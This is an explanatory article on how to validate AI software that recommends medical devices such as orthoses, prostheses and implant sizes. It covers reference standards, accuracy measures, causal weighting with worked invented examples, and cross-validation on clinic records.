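# Validating AI systems that recommend medical devices: external validation, clinician override and safety reporting

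## What these systems recommend and how a recommendation becomes a prescription

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations for a care decision, such as a warning when a doctor orders two drugs that interact badly. A device recommender is a decision support system that recommends a device, a device component or a device size for one patient. It might propose an insole with a soft heel, a particular prosthetic foot, or a size 4 knee implant. The physical product it proposes is the recommended device. Some of these programs are also medical devices in law, so they are regulated and their makers have a manufacturer's duties.

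Prescribers have reasons to want help choosing a device. A team treating someone with a below-knee amputation can pick from more than 300 commercial ankle-foot products, and *Toward evidence-based prescription of prosthetic ankle-foot devices*, a multisite trial from 2026, attributes the choice largely to the team's professional judgement. Galbert and Buis (2024), in *Exploring Factors for Prescription and Validation of Actuated Upper Limb Devices*, surveyed 60 allied health professionals, most of them prescribers, about powered devices for the hand and arm. The barriers they found included a lack of standardised prescription methods and too little time with each patient.

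Prescribing still follows patterns. Monaghan and colleagues, whose work the 2024 editorial *Advances in technology-assisted rehabilitation* summarises, reviewed the records of 174 people treated at one US military hospital. Using facts such as sex, cause of amputation and time since injury, they correctly classified 72% of the first prosthetic feet those people received. A model can learn habits that regular, but this result doesn't show whether they are worth learning.

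Diagnostic software stops a step earlier, naming a condition or giving its probability but leaving the treatment open. In *A Hierarchical Machine Learning–Based Framework for Clinical Decision Support*, Jung, Yang and Kim (2026) point out that most earlier machine learning for feet worked this way, sorting feet into types. But a diagnosis of flat foot does not determine which insole to prescribe. Clinicians combine supports, cushions and base materials, and two patients with the same diagnosis can go home with different combinations. Jung and colleagues left the diagnosis out of their model's inputs and used foot measurements instead.

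Recommendations also differ from diagnoses in what makes them wrong. A diagnosis is true or false when it is made, and a better test can often settle which. A recommendation is partly a prediction of what will happen if the patient wears one insole rather than another, and nobody can observe the same patient at the same time with both.

### Components, types, sizes, and whether to prescribe at all

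A foot orthosis is a shaped insole that supports or realigns the foot. A clinician assembles it from components such as a cork or foam base, a heel cushion, a small dome that spreads pressure under the forefoot, and a plate that alters how the feet turn in walking. Jung and colleagues used 6,462 visits to a hospital clinic in Daejeon, South Korea, between 2015 and 2020 to train a model to predict which of 15 such components the clinician had prescribed.

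Other systems choose among whole products. In *OSCAR* (2013), Danial-Saad, Kuflik and colleagues describe a recommender they built to match people with disabilities to computer pointing devices (mice and their alternatives). *Effectiveness of a clinical decision support system for pointing device prescription* (2015) covers a later test with 55 occupational therapists. According to *Researchers Develop AI Prosthesis Recommendation System* (2026), in the trade magazine The O&P EDGE, ProsthetiX-AI recommends prostheses using inputs that include amputation level, mobility class, other illnesses and body weight.

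Size is the most studied type of recommendation in joint replacement. *3D imaging‐based AI models outperform demographic models and excel in tibial sizing* (Elsheikh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 studies of software that predicts knee implant sizes before surgery. Some models use only age, sex, height, weight and body mass index. Others read X-rays or CT scans, and one uses 22,476 variables. Most models recommend one size for the thigh-bone part and one for the shin-bone part, although some propose up to 14 surgical parameters, including position and alignment. Researchers measure how often these tools predict the exact size and how often they come within one size, and the two rates can differ widely. The models without imaging predicted the exact thigh-bone size 46% of the time and came within one size 92% of the time.

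The 2025 scoping review *Use of Artificial Intelligence on Imaging and Preoperatory Planning* lists a comparison in which a deep learning tool that reads plain X-rays predicted the exact thigh-bone size in 89% of cases, against 62% for the surgeon. In 36 of 39 operations to replace a failed hip implant, the AIHIP planning program predicted the cup size that the surgeon used, according to *A study on the feasibility and initial outcomes*.

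Yapıcı (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, counts implant sizing among the bounded tasks whose output someone can check directly. That holds only up to a point because, as Elsheikh and colleagues note, the same knee may reasonably accept more than one size, depending on where the surgeon positions the implant.

An implantable collamer lens is a thin lens that a surgeon places behind the iris, in front of the eye's own lens, to correct strong short sight. Its size affects the vault, the gap between the implant and the natural lens. A vault that is too small is associated with cataract, and one that is too large may narrow the eye's drainage angle and raise the pressure inside the eye. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting post-operative vault and optimal implantable collamer lens size using machine learning*, trained models to predict both the vault and the appropriate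 size. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learning prediction of high implantable collamer lens vault using angle-to-angle anatomy*, instead predict the risk of a high vault for a size the surgeon has already picked.

In principle, a surgeon could run that prediction for each of the four sizes in the study (12.1, 12.6, 13.2 and 13.7 mm) and choose the size with the best predicted result, which would turn the prediction into a recommendation. But every eye in the data received a size chosen with the manufacturer's calculator. The records therefore include few eyes with a size the calculator would have ruled out, which are the cases where a surgeon would most want a second opinion.

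The last kind of output is a prediction of whether the patient needs a device at all. After a stroke, many people cannot lift the front of the foot, and an ankle-foot orthosis, a brace around the ankle and foot, keeps it from dragging. In *Machine learning analysis to predict the need for ankle foot orthosis*, Choo, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe a recurring problem in which a patient pays for a brace prescribed a month after the stroke, then recovers two weeks later and no longer needs it. Using records from 474 patients, they trained models on data from about 16 days after the stroke to predict who would still need a brace at six months.

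"Need" here means an ankle-lifting strength below 3 on the standard 0-to-5 muscle scale. The model predicts strength, and a fixed rule converts it into need. A brace also steadies the ankle from side to side, but a patient who can lift the foot and has an unstable ankle would count as not needing one.

### Rules, learned models and language models

OSCAR matches users with pointing devices using an ontology, which is a structured vocabulary of the things in a field and how they relate, and a set of IF-THEN rules. Its developers wrote both, rather than training a model on patient data. A rule might, for example, exclude any device that needs a grip if the user cannot close their hand. Anyone can read and dispute such a rule, but a patient whom the rule-writers did not foresee gets a poor match or none. Rules can also allow for degrees. *A Sensor-Based Decision Support System for Transfemoral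 Socket Rectification* presents a 2021 system whose fuzzy rules, in which a pressure can count as partly too high, imitate how a prosthetist reshapes the socket of an above-knee prosthesis.

Learned models use past cases instead of written rules. Jung and colleagues used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. Nobody had to write a rule for when a heel cushion is appropriate, so there is none to look up. The researchers could show which measurements mattered on average, but the software does not yet explain its output for an individual patient.

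Rule-based systems are still common. For footwear that takes pressure off diabetic foot ulcers, *A Narrative Review of Clinical Decision Support Systems in Offloading Footwear* (Kumar, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) counted 25 knowledge-based systems, eight machine learning applications, and 12 guidelines and protocols. As of August 2025, the review found no working system that turned a patient's data into specific design features, such as the angle of a curved "rocker" sole.

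Language models are mostly used to explain recommendations. ProsthetiX-AI uses them to retrieve peer-reviewed evidence and justify its output with it. A retrieved paper may not apply to the patient even if it is real, and a fluent justification is weak evidence of how the software reached its answer. In FISICA, a commercial service from South Korea, rules use foot-pressure readings to filter and rank a catalogue of 699 shoes, and the language model may only explain the stored result (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *FISICA*). The company offers it as a fitness and wellness service, and its developers warn that the scores are "catalog ranks, not probabilities of benefit".

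### One patient, from measurement to follow-up

Suppose a 50-year-old with flat feet and sore heels comes to a clinic that runs software like Jung and colleagues' foot orthosis model. The steps in this example follow their design, though they have tested the model only on past records.

The clinician first measures the patient. The basic version of the model needs age, sex and the angle of each heel when the patient stands relaxed, and the program calculates the sum and difference of the two angles. A fuller version adds how far the joint below the ankle tilts inward and outward. Clinicians took those extra measurements only when they saw a reason to, in 3,717 of the 6,462 visits, so the fuller version was trained on a selected group of patients. Clinicians can misread an angle or swap left for right, and instruments also introduce errors. FISICA's scale senses pressure on a 1 cm grid and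 often fails to register the toes, in which case the software estimates the foot's length partly from a template. In the lens study, staff did not standardise or record the lighting, although pupil diameter, which changes with light, was one of the inputs.

In this design, the software then runs 15 separate models, one for each component, and each makes a yes-or-no prediction. Because the models run separately, two components that make little sense together can both score high. The software also doesn't use X-rays or MRI scans, so it can miss a deformity that only imaging would reveal.

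The raw scores become probabilities through Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{As + B}}$$

Here *s* is the raw score, and the procedure chooses *A* and *B* so that *p* matches how often clinicians prescribed the component. This agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. If calibrated software gives 100 patients a 70% probability for a heel cushion, about 70 of them should turn out to have been prescribed one. The 70% is the chance that clinicians at that one hospital would have prescribed the cushion, not the chance that it will help.

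The software may show a ranked list of all 15 components, or only those whose probability clears a cutoff. Jung and colleagues set a strict cutoff for each component to avoid needless additions, and at that setting the software left out 71% of what clinicians had prescribed. A ranked list leaves less out but gives the clinician more to review. When knee software prints a single size, the clinician can't tell a near tie between sizes 4 and 5 from a clear 4.

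There is no prescription until the clinician has accepted, modified or rejected each component the software recommends. Rejecting or changing a recommendation is called an override. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, either by following wrong advice or by missing something the software did not mention. Omissions are the greater concern when the software uses a strict cutoff, because it may not show a component the patient needs, such as a forefoot dome, and a hurried clinician may take its absence as advice against it.

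Someone then has to make and fit the orthosis, and a correct component in the wrong position can still hurt the patient. In diabetic footwear, several of the protocols that Kumar and colleagues reviewed have the fitter measure pressure inside the shoe and keep modifying it until the peak falls to about 200 kilopascals or drops by at least a quarter. This takes several rounds because relieving one area can load another, as in simulations of the socket system, where stronger corrections relieved the sensitive areas but raised the pressure elsewhere.

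Follow-up should reveal whether the patient wears the orthosis and whether the heels still hurt. If nobody records the answers, developers may train a later version of the model on this prescription as though it had worked. Monitoring follow-up results can also reveal drift, a change over time in patients, measurements, products or practice that alters the model's performance. If the orthosis may have caused or contributed to harm, the clinic can file an adverse event report with a regulator or the manufacturer.

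### Why a device is harder to recommend than a drug

A drug prescription specifies the same dose of the same compound whichever pharmacist fills it, but the same device recommendation can lead to different products, even before fitting. Tacca and colleagues (also summarised in the 2024 editorial) measured 33 combinations of size and stiffness category in one commercial prosthetic foot. Within a single category, stiffness changed significantly with foot size, and it changed again when they added a shoe. A recommendation of "category 4" can therefore mean slightly different products for different patients, and the prosthetist's alignment and socket work add further variation.

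Patients can usually stop taking a tablet, and they can take an insole out of the shoe, but removing or replacing an implant requires another operation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) note in *Use of neural networks to predict vault values* that a collamer lens sometimes needs one when the vault is above or below the prediction. Whether to reoperate is a matter of judgement. Yu and Qin (2026) conclude in *Implantable collamer lens surgery for high myopia* that no single vault figure guarantees safety or requires an exchange. Elsheikh and colleagues link inaccurate sizing of knee implants to early revision surgery.

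Harm from a device can also develop slowly or go unnoticed. Li and colleagues measured vault one week after surgery, which is too soon for most cataracts to appear. Kumar and colleagues report that patients with diabetes often wear their protective footwear for only 22% to 60% of the daily wearing time, whereas wear above 80% is associated with faster healing and fewer new ulcers. An unworn shoe causes no injury that anyone would report, and the prescription record looks the same as if the patient had worn it every day.

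Device recommendations also depend on a changing catalogue, because manufacturers revise and withdraw models, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same for as long as the drug is on sale. Eight of the 13 knee studies used software trained on implants from a single manufacturer, so a hospital that changes supplier may find that the recommended size no longer matches any implant it stocks. A redesign can also change which mistakes matter. Newer collamer lenses have a central port that has reduced some complications of a low vault, so software tuned on the older lens could steer surgeons away from a risk that is now smaller.

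### Reading the accuracy figures: ten patients

Most published results for these systems use a few measures, which a small invented example can illustrate. Ten patients visit a clinic. The software gives each one a probability for a heel cushion and recommends it at 50% or more. The last column shows what the clinician prescribed.

| Patient | Probability | Software recommends | Clinician prescribed |
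|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | yes | yes |
| B | 80% | yes | yes |
| C | 70% | yes | no |
| D | 60% | yes | yes |
| E | 55% | yes | no |
| F | 40% | no | no |
| G | 30% | no | yes |
| H | 20% | no | no |
| I | 10% | no | no |
| J | 5% | no | no |

Sensitivity is the share of prescribed items that the software recommends. The clinician prescribed the cushion for four patients and the software recommended it for three of them, so sensitivity is 75%. Specificity is the share of unprescribed items that the software does not recommend, which is four of six, or 67%. Positive predictive value is the share of recommended items that the clinician prescribed, which is three of five, or 60%.

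With the cutoff at 75%, only A and B get the recommendation. Specificity and positive predictive value both rise to 100%, and sensitivity drops to 50%. Each of these figures therefore means little without the cutoff and the others.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the cutoff. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient who was prescribed the item above a random patient who was not. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of such patients, and the prescribed patient scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring would give about 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability in the table would leave it at 0.83, even though the probabilities would then be badly calibrated.

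Positive predictive value also depends on how common the item is. If sensitivity and specificity stayed at 75% and 67% but clinicians prescribed the component to only one patient in 100, the software would recommend it to about a third of patients, and about 2% of those recommendations would be right. The effect was milder in the lens study. At one illustrative cutoff, the model flagged 133 of 279 eyes, including 65 of the 77 that went on to have a high vault. Sensitivity was 84.4% and specificity was 66.3%, but slightly more than half of the flagged eyes did not develop a high vault.

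The last column of the table is the reference standard, the answer researchers score the recommendation against. Here it is a past prescription, but it could instead be the device size the surgeon implanted or the patient's outcome. If patient G never needed the prescribed cushion, researchers would score the software's correct recommendation as an error.

It also matters whose records are used for validation. Internal validation uses patients from the same source as the training data whom the developers held back from training. External validation tests the unchanged model on patients from other clinics or from a later period. A silent trial runs the software during routine care, where measurements have their usual gaps, but hides its output from clinicians so that it cannot affect treatment.

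## What the software's recommendation is compared with

The software in the ten-patient example would probably have had a different sensitivity if researchers had scored it by whether each patient's heel still hurt three months later. An accuracy figure for a device recommender therefore means little unless the reader knows which reference standard was used. Researchers use past prescriptions, implanted sizes, patients' outcomes, plans that surgeons approved before operating, and measurements taken after the operation.

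### Prescriptions, implanted sizes and approved plans

Past prescriptions are easy to collect because the clinic already has them on file. Jung and colleagues used them as a "pragmatic reference standard" for their foot orthosis model. A match shows that the software agrees with the clinic's prescribing, but the prescription itself may not have helped the patient much. *Effects of Orthotic Interventions on Pain, Balance, and Plantar Pressure*, a 2026 review of insoles for flexible flat feet, rests on a single study for each of those three outcomes, and the results for pain and balance have wide margins of error. Software that matched such prescriptions perfectly would therefore be recommending a treatment of uncertain benefit.

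Joint replacement has a better record for comparison, because the surgeon can measure the cut bone and try out temporary parts, and the hospital logs the size implanted. But that size also reflects how the surgeon works. *Developing and validating machine learning models to predict acetabular cup size* (Oettl, Weinblatt and colleagues, 2025) used 30,583 hip replacements from one hospital to predict the size of the cup that lines the hip socket. Sex and height were the strongest predictors, but the surgeon's route into the joint also helped, and the approach from behind went with larger cups. Since the route doesn't change the patient's pelvis, the model was partly predicting how surgeons at that hospital operate, or which patients they operate on from behind.

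Heart specialists have used the same standard. In *Comparative Study of Automated Real-Time Left Atrial Appendage Sizing*, Kanschik, Polzin and colleagues (2025) tested software that measures a small pouch in the heart, which doctors close off in some patients to prevent strokes. The software's choice of closure device matched the implanted one in 86% of 66 patients. The two choices were not independent, because the software measures ultrasound images and ultrasound also guided the doctors' choice. The average diameter was 21.0 mm on CT scans and 18.3 mm with the software, so doctors who sized from CT might have picked different devices, which would have lowered the software's match rate.

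The software's recommendation can also be compared with the plan the surgeon approves before the operation. With some knee systems, the manufacturer sends a draft plan, the surgeon corrects it, and researchers train a model to predict the corrected version. This plan records what the surgeon intended before the operation, but the surgeon may change it in theatre. In *Agreement and Systematic Differences Between Intraoperative ROSA Hip-Knee-Ankle Measurements*, a 2026 study of robot-assisted knee replacement, the planned size matched the implanted size for 42.3% of thigh-bone parts and 80.8% of shin-bone parts. Software that copied those plans perfectly would score 42% on thigh-bone size if researchers compared its recommendations with the implants.

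Comparing the software's draft with the approved plan is also partly circular, because the surgeon sees the draft before approving the plan. A surgeon who opens a draft showing size 5 may keep it, even if they would have chosen a 4 without the draft, and the software's choice then counts as correct.

Reviewers don't always agree on which standard a study used. *Reliability of artificial intelligence in predicting total knee arthroplasty component sizes* (Salman, Khatkar and colleagues, 2023) lists all four of its studies as scored against operating-room records. Elsheikh and colleagues cover the same four studies but describe two differently. In their account, one model, with reported accuracies of 82.2% and 85% for the two knee parts, predicts the surgeon's corrected plan. Another is scored against the size that best fits a 3D model of the patient's bone, built from an MRI scan. Such a geometric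 standard doesn't copy any surgeon's habits, but it leaves out where the surgeon will place the implant and how tight the ligaments are.

These differences make it hard to compare types of model. In the averages that Elsheikh and colleagues report, software that reads X-rays predicts the exact size of the thigh-bone implant more often than software that reads CT or MRI scans (86.7% against 80.0%), although a CT scan captures more of the anatomy. But three of the four X-ray studies compared predictions with implanted sizes, while at least two of the CT and MRI studies compared them with plans, so the gap may have more to do with that difference than with the type of image.

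### Measuring the result: lens vault

Vault, the gap between an implanted collamer lens and the eye's own lens, looks like a way around this, because a scanner measures it after surgery. It also gives a sense of how much room there is to improve on current practice. Of the 279 eyes that Li and colleagues studied, all sized with the manufacturer's calculator, 27.6% had a vault above 750 µm a week after surgery and 9.3% had one below 250 µm. A model that agreed with the calculator every time would have agreed with a choice that missed the range in more than a third of eyes. (The researchers set those limits for analysis only.)

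Their models first used the width of the cornea, the usual external measurement. Using the internal width of the eye instead, measured from angle to angle, cut the average error in predicted vault from 199 µm to 181 µm and raised the AUROC for a high vault from 0.743 to 0.805. That is still a large error for a range only 500 µm wide, since an eye with a predicted vault of 600 µm could easily end up above 750 µm. The predicted probabilities were also too high for the eyes the model rated as low risk and too low for those it rated as high risk.

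An earlier and larger study, by Chen and colleagues in 2023, had an average error of 131 µm across 1,941 eyes, using measurements from three instruments. The team also wanted software that recommends a lens size, which required a correct size for each eye. They used the implanted size, but only for eyes where the resulting vault was between 250 and 750 µm. This is better than using the implanted size for every eye, because a lens that fitted badly can't count as correct.

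Training and testing both left out the 654 eyes, a third of the total, in which the original lens choice had missed the range. Nobody knows which size would have been right for them. On the remaining eyes, the best model picked the implanted size 89.5% of the time. The 12.6 mm lens had been implanted in 53% of those eyes, so a program that always chose it would score about 53%. Without data from the three main instruments, the model scored 54%, which means it had learned almost nothing. Some eyes would also have done well with either of two neighbouring sizes, so the software could be marked wrong for choosing a lens that would have worked.

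Wang, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Research on a New Model for Predicting Vault After Implantable Collamer Lens*, fitted a simple formula to 92 eyes:

$$\text{vault} = -1711.7 - 166.8\,S + 378.6\,W + 506.8\,D - 11.8\,T$$

Vault is in µm. *S* is the lens size, *W* the width of the cornea and *D* the depth of the eye's front chamber, all in mm, and *T* is an angle in degrees that describes the position of the tissue supporting the lens. On 204 later eyes, the formula overestimated vault by about 200 µm on average, and individual errors ranged from roughly 175 µm too low to 580 µm too high.

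The study also reports that 88.2% of the later eyes had an ideal vault, which it defines more loosely as 250 to 1000 µm. This percentage is based on the eyes' actual vaults, and the study describes sizing the lenses with the manufacturer's calculator. It therefore doesn't measure the formula's success, because it would have been the same whatever the formula had predicted.

The minus sign in front of lens size is a bigger problem. By this formula, replacing a 12.6 mm lens with a 13.2 mm lens in the same eye lowers the vault by 100 µm. But a longer lens in the same space should arch more, and the eyes that Li and colleagues studied fit that expectation. Among the fifth of eyes with the smallest lenses relative to the eye, 14% had high vault, compared with 61% of the fifth with the relatively largest lenses. The minus sign probably arose because large eyes get large lenses and 92 eyes were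 too few to separate the two effects. The margin of error for the lens-size coefficient just reaches zero.

The formula might still be useful for predicting the vault of a lens the surgeon has already chosen. But a surgeon who used it to choose the lens and was worried about a high vault would pick a bigger lens. So a model can predict a measured result reasonably well and still be wrong about what would happen if the surgeon did something different.

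### How the patient got on

Vault matters because it affects the risk of cataracts and raised eye pressure, and knee implant size matters because it affects pain and movement, so the most direct standard is the patient's own result. Few studies use that standard. In his review of joint-replacement AI, Yapıcı could confirm an observed benefit to patients or clinical workflow in only 8 of 172 publications. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Implant Positioning, Dislocation Risk Prediction, and Surgical Indications*, a 2026 review, describes one study in which patients had better short-term function scores after surgeons planned their knees with AI. That study involved 60 knees and did not randomize patients, so the groups may have differed from the start.

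For devices that patients can take off, researchers could also count abandonment, when a patient stops using the device. This reveals problems that a clinic visit misses, such as a brace that doesn't fit inside the patient's shoes. Researchers would need to record why each patient stopped, because otherwise a stroke patient who stops wearing an ankle brace because the foot has recovered would count the same as one who stops because the brace rubs.

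### Why agreement doesn't measure benefit

Agreement with past practice is a good measure only when past choices were reliably the best ones. Otherwise, software scores well for repeating the clinic's mistakes. If a clinic rarely prescribes a certain prosthetic foot because nobody there has been trained to fit it, the software will learn to leave that foot out, and a test on the clinic's own records will count the omission as correct.

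The mistake is hard to correct from the records, because they never show how the same patient would have done with the other device. Researchers have to estimate this from other patients, which is difficult.

Suppose a clinic has treated 200 patients with one of two devices. The numbers are invented.

| Patients | Device | Number treated | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | A | 80 | 60 | 75% |
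| Active | B | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Frail | A | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Frail | B | 80 | 56 | 70% |

One recommender follows the clinicians' majority choice in each group, so it recommends A for active patients and B for frail ones. It matches the clinicians' choice in 160 of 200 cases (80%). Another always recommends B and matches in 100 of 200 cases (50%). An accuracy test would rank it far below the first, even though B did better than A in both groups.

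### Estimating a recommender's value from past records

Inverse-probability weighting turns that observation into a number. The idea is to look only at patients who happened to get the device the software would have recommended, and to count each of them more heavily if patients like them rarely got it. The estimated value of the recommender is:

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}[A_i = \pi(X_i)]\; Y_i}{e(A_i \mid X_i)}$$

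Here *n* is the number of patients, and the sum has one term for each patient *i*. *X* is the information in the patient's record, which in this example is just "active" or "frail". *A* is the device the patient received, and *π(X)* is the device the software would recommend for someone with that record. The term **1**[*A* = *π(X)*] equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. *Y* is the result, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. *e(A|X)* is the probability that a patient with record *X* would receive device *A*, which researchers usually have to estimate.

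For the recommender that copies the majority, the matching patients are the active ones who got A and the frail ones who got B. Patients in both groups had an 80% chance of getting that device, so each success counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25. The 60 successes among active patients therefore count as 75, and the 56 among frail patients count as 70. The total is 145 out of 200, a success rate of 72.5%, compared with 71% for the clinicians.

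For the recommender that always recommends B, the frail patients again contribute 70. Only 20% of active patients got B, so each of the 18 successes among them counts five times, contributing 90. The total is 160 out of 200, or 80%. This is 7.5 percentage points higher than the result for the other recommender, which agrees with the clinicians more often.

That lead depends heavily on 20 people. If two more of them had failed, the estimate would drop from 80% to 75%. A rough 95% interval for the gap between the two recommenders runs from just below zero to about 16 percentage points, so these records would justify a proper trial of B in active patients, but not much more.

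The estimate also depends on two assumptions. The first is that, for every kind of patient, clinicians sometimes used each device the software might recommend. If no active patient had ever received B, no formula could make up for the missing results. The second is that there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that nothing missing from the record influenced both the choice of device and the result.

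Suppose the second assumption fails. Among the 100 "active" patients, 64 had poor balance, an early sign of frailty that the clinicians noticed but nobody recorded. Device B needed extra fitting visits, so among active patients the clinicians offered it mostly to those with good balance.

| Active patients | Got A | Successes with A | Got B | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20 | 20 (100%) | 16 | 16 (100%) |
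| Poor balance | 60 | 40 (67%) | 4 | 2 (50%) |
| All active | 80 | 60 (75%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |

The bottom row is unchanged, so the original records would look the same. But steady patients now do well with either device, and patients with poor balance do better with A. Giving B to all 100 active patients would produce about 68 successes, compared with about 79 for A. If the frail group has no such hidden differences, the true value of always naming B is 69% and that of copying the majority is about 74%, which reverses their earlier ranking.

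The error could equally go the other way. If clinicians had steered the shakier active patients towards B, the records would make B look worse than it is. The records don't show which of these happened. Researchers can calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the result, then ask the clinicians whether any such factor was at work.

Weighting can change the result with real devices too. *Effects of Ankle–Foot Orthoses on Functional Recovery after Stroke* (Momosaki, Abo and colleagues, 2015) used the records of 1,862 stroke patients in Japanese rehabilitation hospitals, 572 of whom had been prescribed an ankle brace. At discharge, patients with a brace scored 91.0 on a scale of independence from 18 to 126, and those without scored 91.3. But the patients with braces had started about ten points lower, and after weighting the scores were 93.2 and 88.0. In effect, the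 weighted comparison is between a recommender that gives everyone a brace and one that gives nobody a brace.

The researchers assumed that prescribing depended heavily on the preferences of individual therapists and hospitals. Such preferences help the comparison because similar patients end up with different treatment, unless the hospitals that prescribe more braces also provide better rehabilitation. The database had no details of each patient's rehabilitation programme. The weights also used length of stay and daily exercise, which staff recorded at discharge. A brace could have affected both, and a patient who stays longer has more time to be prescribed one.

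Lens sizing has the opposite difficulty. When a surgeon follows the manufacturer's calculator closely, unrecorded factors can have little influence on the choice, so hidden confounding is less of a worry. But the records then contain few examples of other sizes to learn from. Randomised comparisons avoid both problems, although they are slower and cost more.

### Is the implanted size good enough for simple sizing?

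A surgeon might reply that this is excessive for knee and hip implant sizes, because choosing a size is closer to measuring than to choosing a treatment, and the surgeon has seen the bone directly. On this argument, the implanted size is a reasonable target, and software that predicts it works as it should.

The implant size the surgeon ends up using is the right comparison when the question is which sizes to have ready. Oettl and colleagues wanted to reduce the number of hip cups that manufacturers ship for each operation. Their model predicted the exact size in only 36.5% of cases, but it came within 2 mm in 82.9% and within 4 mm in 97.3%. They calculated that a hospital could order about five cups per patient instead of 17.

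Some evidence also suggests that an implant one size larger or smaller does little harm. *Impact of femoral mediolateral diameter on femoral component selection* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared two sizing rules in 86 knees. One matched the implant to the front-to-back depth of the thigh bone, and the other let the surgeon go one or two sizes larger when the bone was unusually wide. Patients under the second rule had slightly more pain and less movement in the first months, but the groups were similar after a year. The study was small and not randomised, and its numbers are inconsistent. Nine patients went up two sizes according to the text but 11 according to the table, and neither count fits the average increase of 0.3 sizes in the same table.

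*A Prospective Multicenter Analysis of the Mid-term Outcomes of Component Size Variation* (2025) followed patients who had both knees replaced at once. Those who received a different size in each knee recovered about as well as those who received the same size in both. But the surgeons had matched each implant to its own knee, so the result is evidence that one person's knees can differ, and provides little evidence about the effect of implanting the wrong size.

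The bigger difficulty is what the accuracy figures measure. Philippe, Le Guen and colleagues (2025) predicted knee implant sizes for 227 operations from the patient's sex and shoe size (*Shoes size can predict implant sizes for primary total knee arthroplasty*). Cosendey, Moerenhout and colleagues (2024) had three surgeons agree on their surgical goals and then choose sizes for the same 30 knees from CT scans (*Intra- and inter-operator reliability of three-dimensional preoperative planning in total knee arthroplasty*). The table compares both with the averages from Elsheikh and colleagues. The patients and implants differ between rows, so only large differences mean much.

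| Source of the size | Thigh bone: exact | Thigh bone: within one size | Shin bone: exact | Shin bone: within one size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models using age, sex, height, weight and body mass index | 45.7% | 92.4% | 52.3% | 94.9% |
| Models reading X-rays | 86.7% | 96.4% | 83.6% | 96.9% |
| Models reading CT or MRI | 80.0% | 97.7% | 84.0% | 98.5% |
| Shoe size and sex (Philippe and colleagues) | not given | 92% | not given | 94% |
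| Surgeons compared with one another (Cosendey and colleagues) | 79.6% | 100% | 67.1% | 100% |

Predicting a device's size to within one size is easy. Shoe size predicts it about as well as machine learning models that use body measurements, and is only about five percentage points behind models that need a CT or MRI scan. A developer who reports 95% accuracy within one size has not yet shown that the software is better than using the patient's shoe size.

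Exact matches separate the models better, but the surgeons' choices used for comparison also vary. When the surgeons in the study by Cosendey and colleagues saw the same scan again at least a week later, each chose the same thigh-bone size only 77% to 90% of the time. In *Accuracy and Interobserver Reliability of Preoperative Templating of the Tibial Component* (2026), two observers sizing 69 partial knee replacements agreed exactly in 56.5% of cases and came within one size in 98.6%. Because surgeons don't always repeat their own choices, software that matches one surgeon's records 90% of the time may have learned that surgeon's preferences as well as the anatomy, and those preferences might not hold at another hospital. X-ray models also vary widely around their average. *Use of Artificial Intelligence on Imaging and Preoperatory Planning* lists one that chose the exact thigh-bone size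 in only 39.5% of cases.

In the comparison where a deep learning tool scored 89% on knee sizing and the surgeon 62%, the surgeon was estimating from an X-ray before the operation. The correct answer was the size recorded afterwards. The tool was better at predicting a surgeon's eventual choice, which is useful, but the comparison cannot show that software sizes knees better than surgeons, because the scoring treats that choice as always right.

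The implanted size isn't always right. *Role of Image-Free Robotic-Assisted Technology in Enhancing Accuracy of Implant Sizing* cites one study in which 66% of thigh-bone parts and 60% of shin-bone parts overhung the bone, and another in which a thigh-bone overhang of more than 3 mm doubled the risk of knee pain. An implant's position can also cause overhang, but some of those implants were probably too big.

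Elsheikh and colleagues propose a stricter standard, in which the correct size comes from a validated 3D plan with a stated position and alignment, and a second experienced surgeon confirms it. This would remove much of the noise, but the standard would still depend on surgeons' opinions of what is best. The implanted size remains a sensible target for stocking shelves and for catching errors of two sizes or more. Agreement with it can't show that software will leave patients with less pain, because if a patient's knee hurts from an implant that is a size too large, software that would have chosen the smaller one is counted as wrong.

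## Accuracy tests on records from the clinic that built the system

Developers usually test a device recommender first on their own clinic's past records. Jung and colleagues did this with their foot orthosis model, published in September 2026. They also reported how often clinicians had prescribed each of the 15 components, so readers can compare the model with much simpler rules.

Jung, Yang and Kim (2022) had already used records from the same hospital in *Decision Tree-Based Foot Orthosis Prescription for Patients with Pes Planus*. They trained a decision tree to choose between two orthoses for flat feet, a gait plate and an arch support with heel cups, leaving out 1,130 of 1,548 patients because some measurements were missing. The tree agreed with the clinician for 80.16% of the test patients, or 101 out of 126 as implied by the article's other percentages. Always choosing the gait plate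 would have matched the clinician's choice for 71 of them, or 56%. The article prints the tree's 15 rules, and four of the seven rules for a gait plate have the same conditions as rules for the arch support, presumably because some conditions that read "less than" should read "more than".

The 2026 model covers far more visits, partly because gradient boosting can work with blank measurements.

### How the researchers split the visits

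Testing a model on the visits it was trained on would overstate its accuracy, so Jung and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the visits into five parts, or folds, trained the model on four and used it to make predictions for the fifth, and repeated this until they had predictions for all five. Each of these "out-of-fold" predictions therefore came from a model that had not been trained on that visit.

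A single small test set gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy. Choo and colleagues kept back 30 patients for the final test of their stroke-brace models. One model had an AUROC of 0.845 on the 89 patients used for validation but only 0.667 on those 30. The 95% interval for the lower figure was 0.505 to 0.829, so the model could have been anything from little better than chance to fairly good.

Jung and colleagues also kept the mix of prescriptions similar across folds and put all of a patient's visits in the same fold. A patient who comes twice probably has similar heel angles and gets a similar insole both times. If one visit is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the model can score well by recognising the patient, which won't help with new patients. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during training.

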